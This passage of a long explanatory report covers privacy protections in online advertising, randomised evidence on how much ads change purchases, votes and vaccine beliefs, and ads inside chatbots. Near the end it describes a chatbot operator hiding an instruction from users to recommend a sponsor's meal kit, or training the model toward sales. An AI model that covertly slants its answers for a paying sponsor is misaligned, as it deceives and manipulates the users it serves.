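The left side is the probability that one dataset gives a result in S, and the right side limits how far that probability can exceed the same probability for the other dataset. A smaller ε keeps the two probabilities closer and makes the protection stronger. δ is a small allowance for exceptions and can be zero. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, no result can be more than e (about 2.72) times as likely with a person's data as without it.

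Suppose the meal-kit company shows each of two ads to 100,000 people, and the ads bring in 2,000 and 2,600 subscriptions. Each person sees only one ad and can subscribe once, so adding or removing somebody changes one of the totals by at most 1. To reach ε = 1, the aggregation service can add to each total a random number from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1. More than 99% of the numbers from this distribution are between −5 and 5, so the company might receive totals of 2,001.3 and 2,599.2.

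Suppose an employee knows what everyone else in the second group did and wants to find out whether one particular woman subscribed. With an exact total, the employee could work out the answer by subtraction. The noisy total can multiply the odds that she subscribed by at most 2.72. If the employee first gave her the same 2.6% chance as anyone else, the noisy total could raise it to at most 6.8%.

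The same noise makes no practical difference to the choice between the ads, because it changes each total by a few subscriptions and the gap is 600. Chance has a larger effect than the noise, since repeating the test with similar people would typically change the second total by dozens of subscriptions. The table shows how much stricter the guarantee could be before it interfered with the choice.

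| ε | Scale of the noise | Most it can multiply the odds about one person | Chance that noise puts the weaker ad ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.72 | Practically zero |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.11 | Practically zero |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.01 | 0.5% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.001 | 36% |

The company will use the second ad. If future viewers resemble the people in the test, each viewer's chance of subscribing will be 2.6% instead of 2.0%, and every 100,000 viewers will bring in about 600 more subscriptions. None of these viewers needs to have been in the test. A woman who had opted out of measurement would see the same ad, because her data would barely have changed the result.

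W3C describes a similar effect in its analysis of the standard. If one advertiser uses its reports to improve its ads, some people will buy from it instead of a competitor, which changes the competitor's data. W3C treats this as a technical problem because the competitor's privacy accounting relies on its data being independent of other companies' reports. W3C concludes that any system of continuous measurement will have this limitation.

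The draft's guarantee also covers less than "one person" suggests, because it applies to one browser, one advertiser's site and one week of impressions at a time. Each browser keeps a privacy budget for every such site, subtracts the ε of each report from it, and starts a new budget for the next week's impressions. Somebody with a phone and a laptop has two sets of budgets. If ten sites each obtain a report with ε = 1 and combine what they learn, the total can reach ε = 10, which allows one result to be about 22,000 times as likely with a person's data as without it. The sites would normally learn far less than this limit allows, but the mathematical guarantee is weak at ε = 10.

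W3C proposes a global budget as a backstop. This budget has to be many times larger than the budget for a single site, or a few sites could use it up and leave nothing for the others. W3C says the global budget is therefore too large to provide meaningful protection alone.

### Smoking and the book club

Cynthia Dwork, one of the four computer scientists who introduced differential privacy in 2006, has explained its limits with the example of a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a certain man smokes then raises his premiums, so the study has harmed him. It might also help him by leading him to quit. But the study would have reached the same conclusion, and the insurer would have raised his premiums, whether or not he took part, so the study has revealed nothing about him as differential privacy defines it.

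Differential privacy limits what a researcher learns from one person's data, but deliberately does not limit what the researcher learns about the world. A guarantee that prevented people from learning that smoking causes cancer would make medical statistics useless. The findings that parents respond to pictures of children and that frightened people buy memory supplements are also about the world, so differential privacy does not prevent anyone from learning them.

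Hogan and colleagues argue that some advertising audiences differ from the smokers because an advertiser can upload a list of identifiable people, such as its own mailing list, and run a campaign aimed only at them. Suppose the list contains the members of a science-fiction book club, and the campaign report suggests that an unusually high share of them have cancer. Science fiction doesn't cause cancer, so the advertiser has learned about the health of a few dozen people whose names it already has, rather than anything general about the world.

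The report would have looked almost the same if any one member had been left out. Even if told this, most members would probably still feel that the advertiser had found out something private.

### Why a useful system has to leak

W3C considers it a protection that advertisers receive information about groups instead of individuals. Hogan and colleagues treat the same information as a possible harm to the group, and prove that any useful advertising system must release some of it.

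Earlier research had mostly examined targeting and reporting separately. Hogan and colleagues model the whole process as a chain of functions. Each person has a list of features, such as being a parent. A filter determines which features the system may use for targeting, and a second function selects the ad. Two more represent which site the person visits and how they respond to the ad. The last two assign credit for conversions and produce the advertiser's report.

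The model does not specify how these functions work, so it covers all three Privacy Sandbox designs. Topics is a filter, an on-device auction picks the ad, and added noise is part of the reporting function.

The proof requires only that the system is slightly useful. More relevant ads must be more likely to appear, people must be more likely to respond to ads that match their features, credit must tend to go to the right ad, and a statistical test on the noisy report must usually give the same result as a test on the exact one.

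Hogan and colleagues then set up a guessing game. A coin toss decides which of two populations the campaign runs in. For instance, 60% of people might be parents in one population and 40% in the other. The advertiser sees only the report and has to guess which population the campaign ran in. If the advertiser can do better than chance, the report contains information about the audience.

Suppose an advertiser can guess correctly five times out of six in a system without privacy protection, using a campaign of n people. Hogan and colleagues prove that in a useful system with differential privacy, the advertiser can still be right about 77% of the time by running a larger campaign. The number of people it needs is less than

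(100n / ε) × (α / α′)

Here α and α′ measure how closely targeting follows people's features without and with the protection. If ε is 0.5 and targeting is equally good in both systems, a campaign with the protection needs to be at most 200 times as large as one without it. In simulations, the difference between the two systems shrank as campaigns grew, because the noise stayed the same size while the totals increased. Hogan and colleagues point out that differential privacy therefore hurts small advertisers more than large ones.

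The proof guarantees that every system leaks something about at least one attribute of the audience, but not that the leak is harmful. The attribute could be a taste for spicy food, and any detectable difference counts as a leak. The proof also assumes that people respond more to ads that resemble them, which is how the meal-kit company learned from ad A that many of its customers were parents. If nobody responded differently to any ad, the reports would reveal nothing about the audience, but advertisers would have no use for them.

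### Hiding facts about an audience

Hogan and colleagues propose attribute privacy, a concept from earlier work by Zhang and others, as a partial remedy. It hides a fact about the whole group, such as the share of an audience who are parents, whereas differential privacy hides whether one person is in the data.

The amount of noise depends on how strongly that fact could affect the report. For one sensitive attribute, the definition is

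Δ = max | E[F | s₁, θ] − E[F | s₂, θ] |

F is the number in the report, such as total conversions, and E is its expected value. The secrets s₁ and s₂ are two possible facts about the audience, for example that everyone in it is a parent or that no one is. θ is a possible population, including how closely parenthood is linked to responding to the ad. Δ is the largest difference that any such pair of secrets could make.

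Suppose 10,000 people see an ad that features a toddler, and 4% of parents and 1% of other people respond. An audience of only parents would produce about 400 conversions, and one with no parents about 100, so Δ is 300. With ε = 1, a simple version of the method would add noise with a scale of 300, compared with 1 for differential privacy. An ad about the ingredients, to which 2.2% of parents and 2.0% of others respond, would need noise with a scale of only 20.

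An advertiser cannot avoid this protection by running a larger campaign. With a million viewers, differential privacy still adds noise with a scale of 1, but Δ for the toddler ad grows to 30,000. The advertiser's results become less accurate, because noise that hides the share of parents also hides much of the ad's success. The method also conceals whether parents prefer one ad to another, which a company may want to know.

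Hogan and colleagues therefore want to protect only sensitive attributes. They compare research on users' attitudes with Google's advertising policies and with European and American law. All three rule out targeting by health, political beliefs or sexuality. Whether other targeting is acceptable depends on its purpose. People are more comfortable when a dating service uses their relationship status to target ads than when a divorce lawyer does.

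Current proposals for private reporting can't distinguish one kind of campaign from another, because the reporting system has no information about what an ad is for or whom it targets. It adds the same noise to reports on a clothing campaign as to reports on one for therapy. Hogan and colleagues suggest giving the system information about the audience, which might also help it detect campaigns that break the rules. This would require sharing more data between systems that designers have kept apart to protect privacy.

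Hogan and colleagues cite an investigation by The Markup, a news site, which found audience labels on the market such as "receptive to emotional messaging" and "heavy buyers of pregnancy tests". They argue that manipulative advertisers use facts about such groups to make their messages more effective. The evidence on tailored wording gives this claim only mixed support, but the same facts could also help an advertiser decide whom to reach.

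Attribute privacy limits what the advertiser learns but does not restrict what the platform does with its own records. In the memory supplement example, the report could completely hide the share of buyers who were frightened about their memory. The platform would still learn that people who visit health forums late at night tend to buy the supplement, and would show them most of the ads.

### Whether a prediction can violate privacy

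The designs so far don't protect what the German philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff calls "predictive privacy". On his account, a company violates someone's predictive privacy if it predicts sensitive information about that person, without their knowledge or against their will, from many other people's data, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom.

Suppose 10,000 volunteers tell a platform that they suffer from depression and agree to let it study their activity. The platform trains a model on their data and applies it to 50 million users who have never mentioned their health. The volunteers consented, and the platform could train the model with differential privacy so that it revealed almost nothing about any one of them. But the platform can now make a good guess at which of the other users have depression. Those users could not have prevented this by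 keeping their own medical history private, because the platform learned the link between activity and depression from the volunteers.

The guess does not violate differential privacy, which protects only the training data, and most of the 50 million are not in that data. To make the guess, the platform also needs targeting data, here each user's recent activity, and protecting the training data does not limit how the platform uses it. The smoker's case is similar, because the insurer combines what it learned from the study with the fact that he smokes.

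Contextual integrity, the theory that Hogan and colleagues use to decide which data is sensitive, holds that information should flow in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. A patient expects a doctor to record symptoms but does not expect an advertiser to receive them. A prediction of depression based on browsing would probably violate these expectations if it reached an advertiser, while a prediction that somebody wants a quick dinner probably would not.

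One reason to prefer a narrow definition is that people make predictions about each other all the time. A bookseller who sees a customer pick up a guide to divorce may well guess why, based on experience with other customers, and few people would call that a violation of privacy. Predictions are also often wrong. In the memory supplement example, 60% of the people with the suspicious browsing pattern are not frightened, so it would be odd to say that a company had discovered their secret fear.

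A defender of predictive privacy can reply that the bookseller makes one guess and usually does nothing with it, while a platform can make millions and act on all of them. A wrong prediction can also harm people, for instance if a lender turns them down because of it. This is a good argument for regulating the predictions, but the harm from a false prediction may be better described as unfair treatment than as a loss of privacy.

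The choice of definition affects the remedy. If the prediction itself is the harm, the law could forbid companies to make it. If the harm lies in how companies use it, the law could let a platform predict who is vulnerable and require it to show those people fewer dubious ads.

Even Mühlhoff's broad concept does not cover all the influence an advertising system can have. The model in the memory supplement example predicts only who will buy, which few people would call sensitive information, even though many of the ads reach frightened people. The company that switched to its better meal-kit ad didn't have to predict anything about individual viewers, because it could show the ad to everybody.

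### What advertisers lose with less data

Less personal data should still make advertising less effective, because the platform has less to base its predictions on. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) measured part of this loss on Facebook and Instagram in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*. They studied the data Meta receives from advertisers' own websites and apps. A shop can install a "pixel", a few lines of code that report each purchase to Meta. Meta trains on these purchases to predict who will buy.

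The experiment ran for one week in autumn 2021, and the main analysis covers 70,909 campaigns aimed at increasing sales. In each campaign, Meta set aside two parts, each with 5% of the audience and budget. It continued to look for likely buyers in one part and looked for people likely to click in the other, since it can observe clicks without the pixel. Both parts had a randomised holdout of 10%, and the researchers used the pixel to count purchases in both.

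Most of the tests were far too small to be informative on their own, so Wernerfelt and colleagues combined them to estimate how effects varied across all the campaigns. The table shows the median cost per incremental customer, and what that cost would be if the advertiser had the median loss.

| Advertisers | Meta looks for buyers | Meta looks for clickers | Increase in cost | Customers lost per $1,000 |
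|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $38.16 | $49.93 | 31% | 6.2 |
| Smaller spenders | $12.37 | $15.82 | 28% | 17.6 |
| Larger spenders | $74.06 | $103.03 | 39% | 3.8 |

For a typical advertiser, $1,000 brought in about 26 extra customers when Meta aimed ads at likely buyers and about 20 when it aimed them at likely clickers, or roughly three quarters as many. Smaller spenders lost many more customers per dollar under click targeting, mainly because their ads had worked better when aimed at buyers, but larger spenders lost a bigger share of their extra customers. About a tenth of the campaigns would have done better if aimed at clickers. Wernerfelt and colleagues suggest that looking for buyers sometimes led Meta to people who would have bought anyway.

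The figure of three quarters comes from an experiment that changed only the outcome the model tried to predict. This removed an important part of the training data, but Meta still used most of the data from other sites and apps as input for targeting, because removing every trace of it was impractical. A complete ban on outside data would probably reduce the effect further, and Wernerfelt and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound on the loss.

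The estimate could also be off in the other direction. Meta used a simpler model for clicks than usual, which may have raised costs in that part of the experiment by about 10%. The experiment also measured what happens when one advertiser loses the data while its competitors keep it. If all of them lost it, ad prices would change and platforms would look for substitutes. Two of the four researchers worked for Meta at the time, and Meta has an interest in showing that the data is valuable. But the holdouts were random, and 94% of the advertiser accounts that saw the invitation stayed in the study.

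Wernerfelt and colleagues also looked at purchases six months later and found that, per dollar, the ads aimed at likely buyers had produced substantially more customers who were still buying. This could mean the data helps people find products they like, but the researchers note that later ads or habit could also explain it. Repeat purchases are weak evidence of benefit, because people badly harmed by gambling also return to casinos.

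Even when Meta's model optimized only for clicks, the typical campaign still gained customers who would not have bought without the ad. To gain as many of them as before, an advertiser would have to spend about 31% more, so people might well see more of its ads.

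## How much advertisements change behaviour and belief

An ad can pay for itself even if it influences very few of the people who see it. In an example from Lewis and Rao's *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), showing an ad to one person costs half a cent and each extra sale earns $30, so the advertiser breaks even when one viewer in 6,000 buys because of it. An effect this small is hard to detect because people's spending varies so much for other reasons. It is also hard to separate from purchases by people the platform chose because they were likely to buy anyway.

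### Small effects and noisy sales

Lewis and Rao analysed 25 experiments in which large American retailers and brokerages spent $2.8 million on online ads. A typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person. The average person spent $7 with the retailer during the campaign, but the standard deviation was $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot.

Suppose the retailer wants a 25% return on its ads and keeps half of each sale as gross profit. The ads then have to raise sales by 35 cents per person. Whether an experiment can detect this depends on

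t = √(N/2) × (difference in average sales ÷ standard deviation of sales)

N is the number of people in each of the two groups. Lewis and Rao count a t above 1.65 as evidence that the ads had some effect. If the ads earn a healthy 25% return, the expected t with a million people in each group is 3.3, which is usually enough to detect the effect. With 100,000 in each group, the expected t is about 1, and the experiment would miss the effect 74% of the time.

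Finding out whether the ads were worth the money is even harder. Telling a 15% return from a 5% loss typically takes hundreds of millions of person-weeks of data. In the published version of the study, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. A retailer whose ads seemed to break even could have lost 50% of what it spent on them or made a 50% return.

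This arithmetic still holds, although large platforms now offer bigger experiments at no extra charge. Lewis and Rao also warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products.

Privacy protections make the effects of advertising harder to detect. In *Privacy-Robust Incrementality Measurement for Advertising Systems under Signal Loss*, Shekhar and Howard (2026) examine reports that leave out some conversions and add noise to the rest. They prove that some of these reports contain too little information for any method to tell reliably whether the ads worked well enough. The effects in their two data sets were small even in the full records, at about 1.1 extra conversions per 1,000 people for online ads and 5 per 1,000 for marketing emails.

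### People who would have bought anyway

Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't can produce an error much larger than the ad's effect. In Lewis and Rao's example, viewers would have been 10 percentage points more likely to buy even without the ad, a gap 600 times the effect the ad needs to break even. That gap is large for most products, though Lewis and Rao call the targeting very modest. Even if the purchase rates without the ad were 2.2% for viewers and 2% for everyone else, the gap would be 12 times the break-even effect.

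In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) used the 663 Facebook experiments mentioned earlier to test whether better data could remove this error. They ignored the control groups and compared people who saw each ad with similar people who did not. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's predicted action rates. The table compares their median results with those of the randomised experiments.

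| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Machine learning | Matching similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as a page view | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases, the better of the two methods overstated the median effect almost fivefold. Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to the data than to the models. Who sees an ad depends on what happened in each auction, and Facebook does not keep those details in a form that would let researchers reconstruct how viewers were chosen. The errors were smaller for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser.

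The first column is some of the best evidence on how well ordinary ads work. A 5% increase in purchases means that out of every 105 buyers who saw the ad, about 100 would have bought without it. These were large campaigns by advertisers who chose to run experiments, so other advertisers may get different results. As Burtch and colleagues explain, a lift test also measures a campaign's effect only on the audience that Meta's algorithms selected, and the same ad might do less for a random group.

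Other large collections of experiments have found similar results. *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) cites one study of 432 Google display campaigns, which raised visits to the advertisers' websites by 8%, and another of 2,892 survey experiments, in which ads raised stated intentions to buy by about 10%. Effects tend to shrink as the outcome gets closer to a purchase.

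An ad can increase sales by changing what people believe about a product or by getting them to notice it. *The Effects of Ads on Beliefs and Implications for Consumer Search* (Dubé, Morozov and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects in a simulated online shop where participants made choices with real incentives. Display ads changed beliefs about a product's price and quality even when the text mentioned neither, and the changed beliefs led to more searches and purchases, but most of the ads' effect came from making products more visible. The experiment measured beliefs and choices in the shop, so it doesn't show whether the beliefs lasted.

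### Removing political ads before the 2020 election

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) tested the combined effect of many campaigns. For the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta removed all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers and showed them other ads instead. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. On Facebook, the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week.

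The researchers measured knowledge and attitudes through surveys, and checked turnout and donations against official records. They found no detectable effect on any of their main outcomes after accounting for the number of outcomes they tested. The 95% intervals exclude an effect of more than 0.043 standard deviations on hostility between the parties' supporters, which is about how much this hostility has grown every two years since 1978. The final survey took place in the two weeks after the election, so the study did not measure later effects.

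A zero average could easily hide opposite effects, because Democrats mostly saw Democratic ads and Republicans mostly saw Republican ones. If both sets of ads worked equally well, much of the change in votes would cancel out. Allcott and colleagues therefore also estimated the ads' effect on each party's supporters. The table gives their estimates for Facebook, with 95% intervals in brackets. A "net vote" is a vote gained by a person's own party or lost by the other, so a voter who switches sides counts as two.

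| Effect of seeing the ads | Democrats | Republicans | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net votes for own party, per 100 people | 2.3 (−0.4 to 4.9) | 1.3 (−2.1 to 4.6) | 2.0 (−0.2 to 4.2) |
| People who voted, per 100 | −1.6 (−4.4 to 1.2) | 0.2 (−3.3 to 3.8) | −0.9 (−3.2 to 1.3) |
| Donations per person | $3.00 (−0.20 to 6.20) | −$0.64 (−3.30 to 2.02) | $0.96 (−1.16 to 3.07) |

(The article labels the turnout figures as percentage points, but its cost calculations treat them as proportions, so −0.016 means 1.6 fewer voters per 100 people.)

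None of these effects is statistically significant, but the intervals include values large enough to have made the ads well worth buying. Under the broader of two definitions of a presidential ad, a party's advantage in ads among its own supporters cost only about $1.39 per person. The best estimate is therefore 14 net votes per $1,000, with an interval from −1 to 30, compared with about 6 in an earlier study of television ads. Even this experiment, the most precise of its kind, doesn't establish whether the ads were useless or a better buy than television.

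The researchers found no clear differences in the effects on attitudes or votes when they looked separately at undecided voters, Black and Hispanic voters, and people likely to see especially many political ads. For another group, Meta removed only ads targeted with data the advertiser had supplied, such as a list of supporters. This group moved towards Trump by 2.7 net votes per 100 people, but this shift was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and removing all political ads had no such effect. Meta collaborated on the study and employed several of the researchers, but it could not block publication.

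### Eight months of ads against Trump

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an entire $8.9 million advertising programme, in answer to the common objection that field experiments test too few ads to matter. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent eight months in 2020 showing voters in five contested states ads for Biden and against Trump. It selected people with Trump support scores between 30 and 70 who probably paid little attention to politics. The experiment compared 1.7 million voters assigned to see the ads with 288,000 in a control group. Those assigned to see the ads received an average of 754 impressions each, or about three a day.

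The researchers used public records to measure whether people voted. On average, the programme changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. This near-zero average seems to combine opposite effects. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from roughly zero to 1.4 points, so the evidence for a difference is fairly weak. The researchers found a larger difference in early voting, but they had not planned that analysis in advance.

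Ballots are secret, so the experiment can't show whether anyone switched candidates. The Trump leaners who didn't vote may have come to think less of Trump, or may only have lost some enthusiasm.

The main results have held up in later checks. *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* lists five corrections, none of which changes a conclusion. In *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original findings from the data and code. They also found a statistically significant average effect on turnout when they used a different method, a causal forest. They attribute the difference to the method and do not think it undermines the original study.

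Smaller experiments also point to modest effects. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised ads by voting precinct, measured the Democratic share of the actual vote, and found a small effect after more than 1.1 million impressions. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three trials of ads meant to get people from under-registered groups to register. The ads reached many people and got plenty of engagement, but the researchers found no effect on registrations.

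### Changing a candidate's rating

Survey experiments ensure that people watch the ad, so the effects should be larger than in an ordinary campaign. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, ran 59 such experiments during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Each week, they randomly assigned people to watch campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then immediately asked them about the candidates. The experiments included 34,000 people and 49 campaign ads.

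The ads moved a candidate's rating by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with an interval from about 0.01 to 0.09. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, but the interval, from about −0.7 to 2.1, includes zero. Participants reported these attitudes within minutes of watching an ad, and the study did not test whether the effects lasted.

Coppock and colleagues designed the study to find out whether small average effects hide large effects on some people. Attack ads and positive ads worked about equally well, as did ads shown to Democrats, Republicans and independents. Effects on candidates' ratings varied more between groups than chance would explain, but not by much. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects eight errors, including a p-value for differences in voting intentions that should have been 0.096 instead of 0.96. This correction weakens the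 evidence for uniform effects, although the differences are still not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

Comparing groups can't rule out that people within the same group responded in opposite ways. But a campaign would need large, predictable differences between groups for targeting, and the study found none.

### Vaccine ads and beliefs

The largest body of evidence on beliefs comes from campaigns about COVID-19 vaccines. Athey and colleagues combined 819 randomised experiments that 174 public health organisations ran on Facebook and Instagram between December 2020 and November 2021. The campaigns cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. Meta surveyed some people who had seen the ads and some in control groups, and collected 1.5 million responses.

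The ads raised the share of favourable answers by 0.55 percentage points, from a baseline of 55.7%. If the effect was the same for everyone the campaigns reached, the ads would have changed the answers of about 11.6 million people, at a cost of $3.41 for each of them. The results varied by question.

| Survey question | Increase in favourable answers, in percentage points (95% interval) | Cost per changed answer |
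|---|---|---|
| Knows where to get a vaccine | 1.23 (0.7 to 1.7) | $0.77 |
| Thinks people they respect would approve | 0.81 (0.3 to 1.3) | $1.00 |
| Thinks vaccines are safe | 0.62 (0.3 to 0.9) | $3.20 |
| Thinks vaccination is important | 0.43 (0.2 to 0.7) | $2.41 |
| Thinks vaccines are effective | 0.45 (−0.1 to 1.0) | $2.43 |
| Trusts the advertiser on vaccines | 0.12 (−0.4 to 0.6) | $11.69 |
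| Is willing to be vaccinated | 0.10 (−0.7 to 0.9) | $17.14 |

The last three effects are not statistically significant, so their cost estimates are unreliable. The clearest gain was in knowing where to get a vaccine, practical information that people can check. The ads also changed some views about vaccine safety and importance, but the experiments did not detect a change in willingness to be vaccinated.

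Athey and colleagues estimate that each additional vaccination cost $5.68. They assumed that 100 extra favourable answers lead to about 60 vaccinations, a ratio based on differences between American counties. But counties where more people trust vaccines may also differ in other ways, and an ad that changes someone's answer may not get them to a clinic. This estimate is much weaker evidence than the $3.41 per extra favourable answer. However, another experiment, which randomised YouTube ads by location and counted vaccinations, produced an estimate of only about $1 per additional vaccination.

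The evidence depends heavily on pooling results from many experiments. Only 99 of the 819 experiments showed a significant effect at the 10% level, and chance alone would have produced about 82. The average experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 6 percentage points or more, over ten times the actual average change, so a health agency that looked only at its own results would usually have learned very little.

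The effects did not clearly vary between experiments, but the ads could still have made some people more suspicious without this showing in the average. The surveys also don't show how long the changed answers lasted. One of the researchers worked for Meta and owned its shares, and Meta paid for another to work on the project. However, the experiments were randomised, and the collection included nearly all the relevant ones, whether or not they had found an effect.

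### How long an effect lasts

Earlier studies cited by Coppock, Green and Porter found that the effects of political messages fade quickly. A newer trial, *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026), found an effect that lasted for months. The researchers selected 73,136 Nigerian users of X who had posted, shared or liked ethnic hate. For 20 weeks, the researchers used ordinary ads to show some of these users a short video in which Nigerian celebrities argued against ethnic hate.

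The group assigned to see the ads posted or shared 2.5% less hate than the control group. Less than half of the group received an ad, and the researchers estimate that those who did posted or shared 5.5% less. About three quarters of the effect remained over the four months after the campaign.

This lasting change in behaviour may not mean that users changed their minds. The same users posted 4.6% less overall, so hate did not fall as a share of their posts. The ads may simply have led them to use X less. The effect appeared mainly among users who had previously posted relatively little hate, and it was not significant among the rest.

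### Whether the industry steers people or oversells itself

Shoshana Zuboff argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that technology companies have moved from predicting people's behaviour to shaping it, and that they sell this power to other businesses. She argues that the companies can steer whole populations towards profitable outcomes without people noticing.

Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital rights activist, replied in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that critics such as Zuboff take the industry's sales pitch too seriously. He thinks targeting mostly helps advertisers find people who are already interested, and that the greater danger comes from monopoly. Tim Hwang's *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020) compares online advertising to the mortgage market before the 2008 crash, because buyers can't see what they are getting and often overpay.

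The experiments are strong evidence that advertisers cannot steer people at will. A programme that showed voters 754 ads each changed turnout by a few people per thousand in the groups it affected. Better technology would have to make ads far more effective to give anyone that kind of control. The largest average gain Meta has reported for its incremental setting is 46%, which would raise an effect of 0.55 percentage points to 0.8.

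The evidence supports Zuboff's concern about whole populations better than the idea of control over individuals. Advertisers in the vaccine campaigns could not choose who would change their answer, but together they changed millions of answers, at a few dollars per changed answer. A shift of half a percentage point could also decide a close election, if ads moved votes that much. Zuboff's argument also covers more than ads, and experiments with ads can't test the influence of a platform's design or of the order in which it shows other posts.

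Hwang is right that advertisers often don't know what they are buying. Lewis and Rao calculate that all American advertising together would have to cause about $3,500 to $5,500 in extra sales per household each year to break even, and they call it an open question whether it does. Large revenues are therefore poor evidence that ads have great power over people. But randomised tests on Facebook show that some ads do increase sales. As *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* points out, a holdout compares total purchases wherever they occur, so an ad gets no credit for merely moving a sale from one shop to another.

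Doctorow's account of targeting fits much of the evidence. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,810 participants in which some Facebook users had their targeted ads replaced with ads meant for other people. These users' clicks fell by 0.25 standard deviations. They also spent 13% less time on Facebook in the long run, which suggests that people prefer relevant ads. Similarly, campaigns in the 2020 election mostly advertised to their own supporters, and 46% of the presidential ads on Facebook asked for donations.

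Targeting ads at people who are already interested can still change what they do. A gambler who is trying to stop already wants to bet, and a well-timed promotion may be enough to restart the habit without persuading the gambler of anything. None of these experiments focused on people like this. If an ad seriously harmed one person in 10,000, the average effect would be almost the same as if it had harmed nobody.

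### Years of exposure

The experiments also can't measure the effect of seeing ads every day for decades. In most of them, both groups had already seen thousands of ads and continued to see ads from other advertisers. A trial of one meal-kit campaign can measure what that campaign added, but not whether years of food advertising have changed what people think of as a normal dinner.

How much small effects add up depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose a new campaign each month moves a belief by 0.5 percentage points. If only a fifth of the accumulated effect survives from one month to the next, the total will level off at about 0.6 points. If nine tenths survives, it will level off at 5 points. There is too little evidence on fading to tell which is closer to the truth. Campaigns for opposing sides may also cancel each other out.

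For years, Facebook has kept a randomly chosen group of users whose feeds carry no ads. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used this nine-year experiment to measure how much money people would want in return for giving up Facebook. Among 53,083 users, the amount did not differ significantly between those who saw ads and those who did not. An earlier version (2024) found that the median amount was about $32 a month, and could have detected a difference of about $3.

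This measures how much people value Facebook, not what they buy or believe. Surveying the same two groups about their purchases, debts and opinions could show far more about the long-term influence of advertising than another trial of a single campaign. The survey would still miss some of that influence, because people without ads on Facebook see ads elsewhere and talk to friends who see them on Facebook.

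## Advertising inside chatbot conversations

Facebook has to infer from clicks and browsing that somebody might want help with dinner. A person talking to a chatbot may say so, and may add that they tried a meal kit last year but gave up because of the packaging. The chatbot can respond to that objection, which an ordinary ad can't. The person may also find it hard to tell whether anybody has paid to influence the response.

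The campaign group Privacy International considered this prospect in *From chatbots to adbots* (November 2024). Microsoft already had ads in its Copilot chatbot and was planning a feature that would draw on the whole conversation instead of only the latest message. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had said that it was not interested in ads at the time. It began testing them in the United States on February 9, 2026.

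### Beside the answer, within it or behind it

The simplest form of chatbot advertising is a labelled ad beside or below the answer. The ad doesn't change what the chatbot writes, and users can ignore it.

A sponsor can also pay for a place within the answer. If a user asks for five quick dinners, a chatbot might list four recipes and a meal kit. If the meal kit is labeled as sponsored, the user can see that somebody paid for it, but not which recipe it replaced.

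In the third form, the sponsor influences the model that writes the answer. The company running the chatbot could add an instruction, hidden from the user, to recommend a certain meal kit whenever it fits. It could also train the model to give answers that lead to sales, much as Meta trained AdLlama to write ad text that gets clicks. There may then be no separate ad to label, because the sponsor influences which facts the model mentions and how favorably it describes the product.

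### How ChatGPT selects an ad

ChatGPT's standard ads take the first form. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI gives the example of a person researching recipes who sees an ad for meal kits or grocery delivery. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to its announcement *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), but Meta takes in that much in about a day and a half.

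Only adults on the Free and Go plans see the ads. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's page of common questions, the company selects ads using the current conversation and basic facts such as general location and language. If personalisation is on, OpenAI can also use past chats, ChatGPT's memory of the user, and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Users can switch personalisation off, and at first OpenAI did not offer it in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

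According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), ChatGPT's ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, then looks for ads that match. A language model trained for the purpose reads the chat and picks out candidate ads. The ad system is separate from the system that writes the answer, so a fault in the ad service does not delay the reply.

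The nominated ads then compete in an auction that takes relevance and bids into account. According to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a company can pay for views or clicks, or have its campaign optimised for conversions. It can also supply "context hints", which are written descriptions of conversations where its product might be useful. A meal-kit company could ask for people planning family dinners, but OpenAI does not guarantee that the company's ad will appear in those chats.

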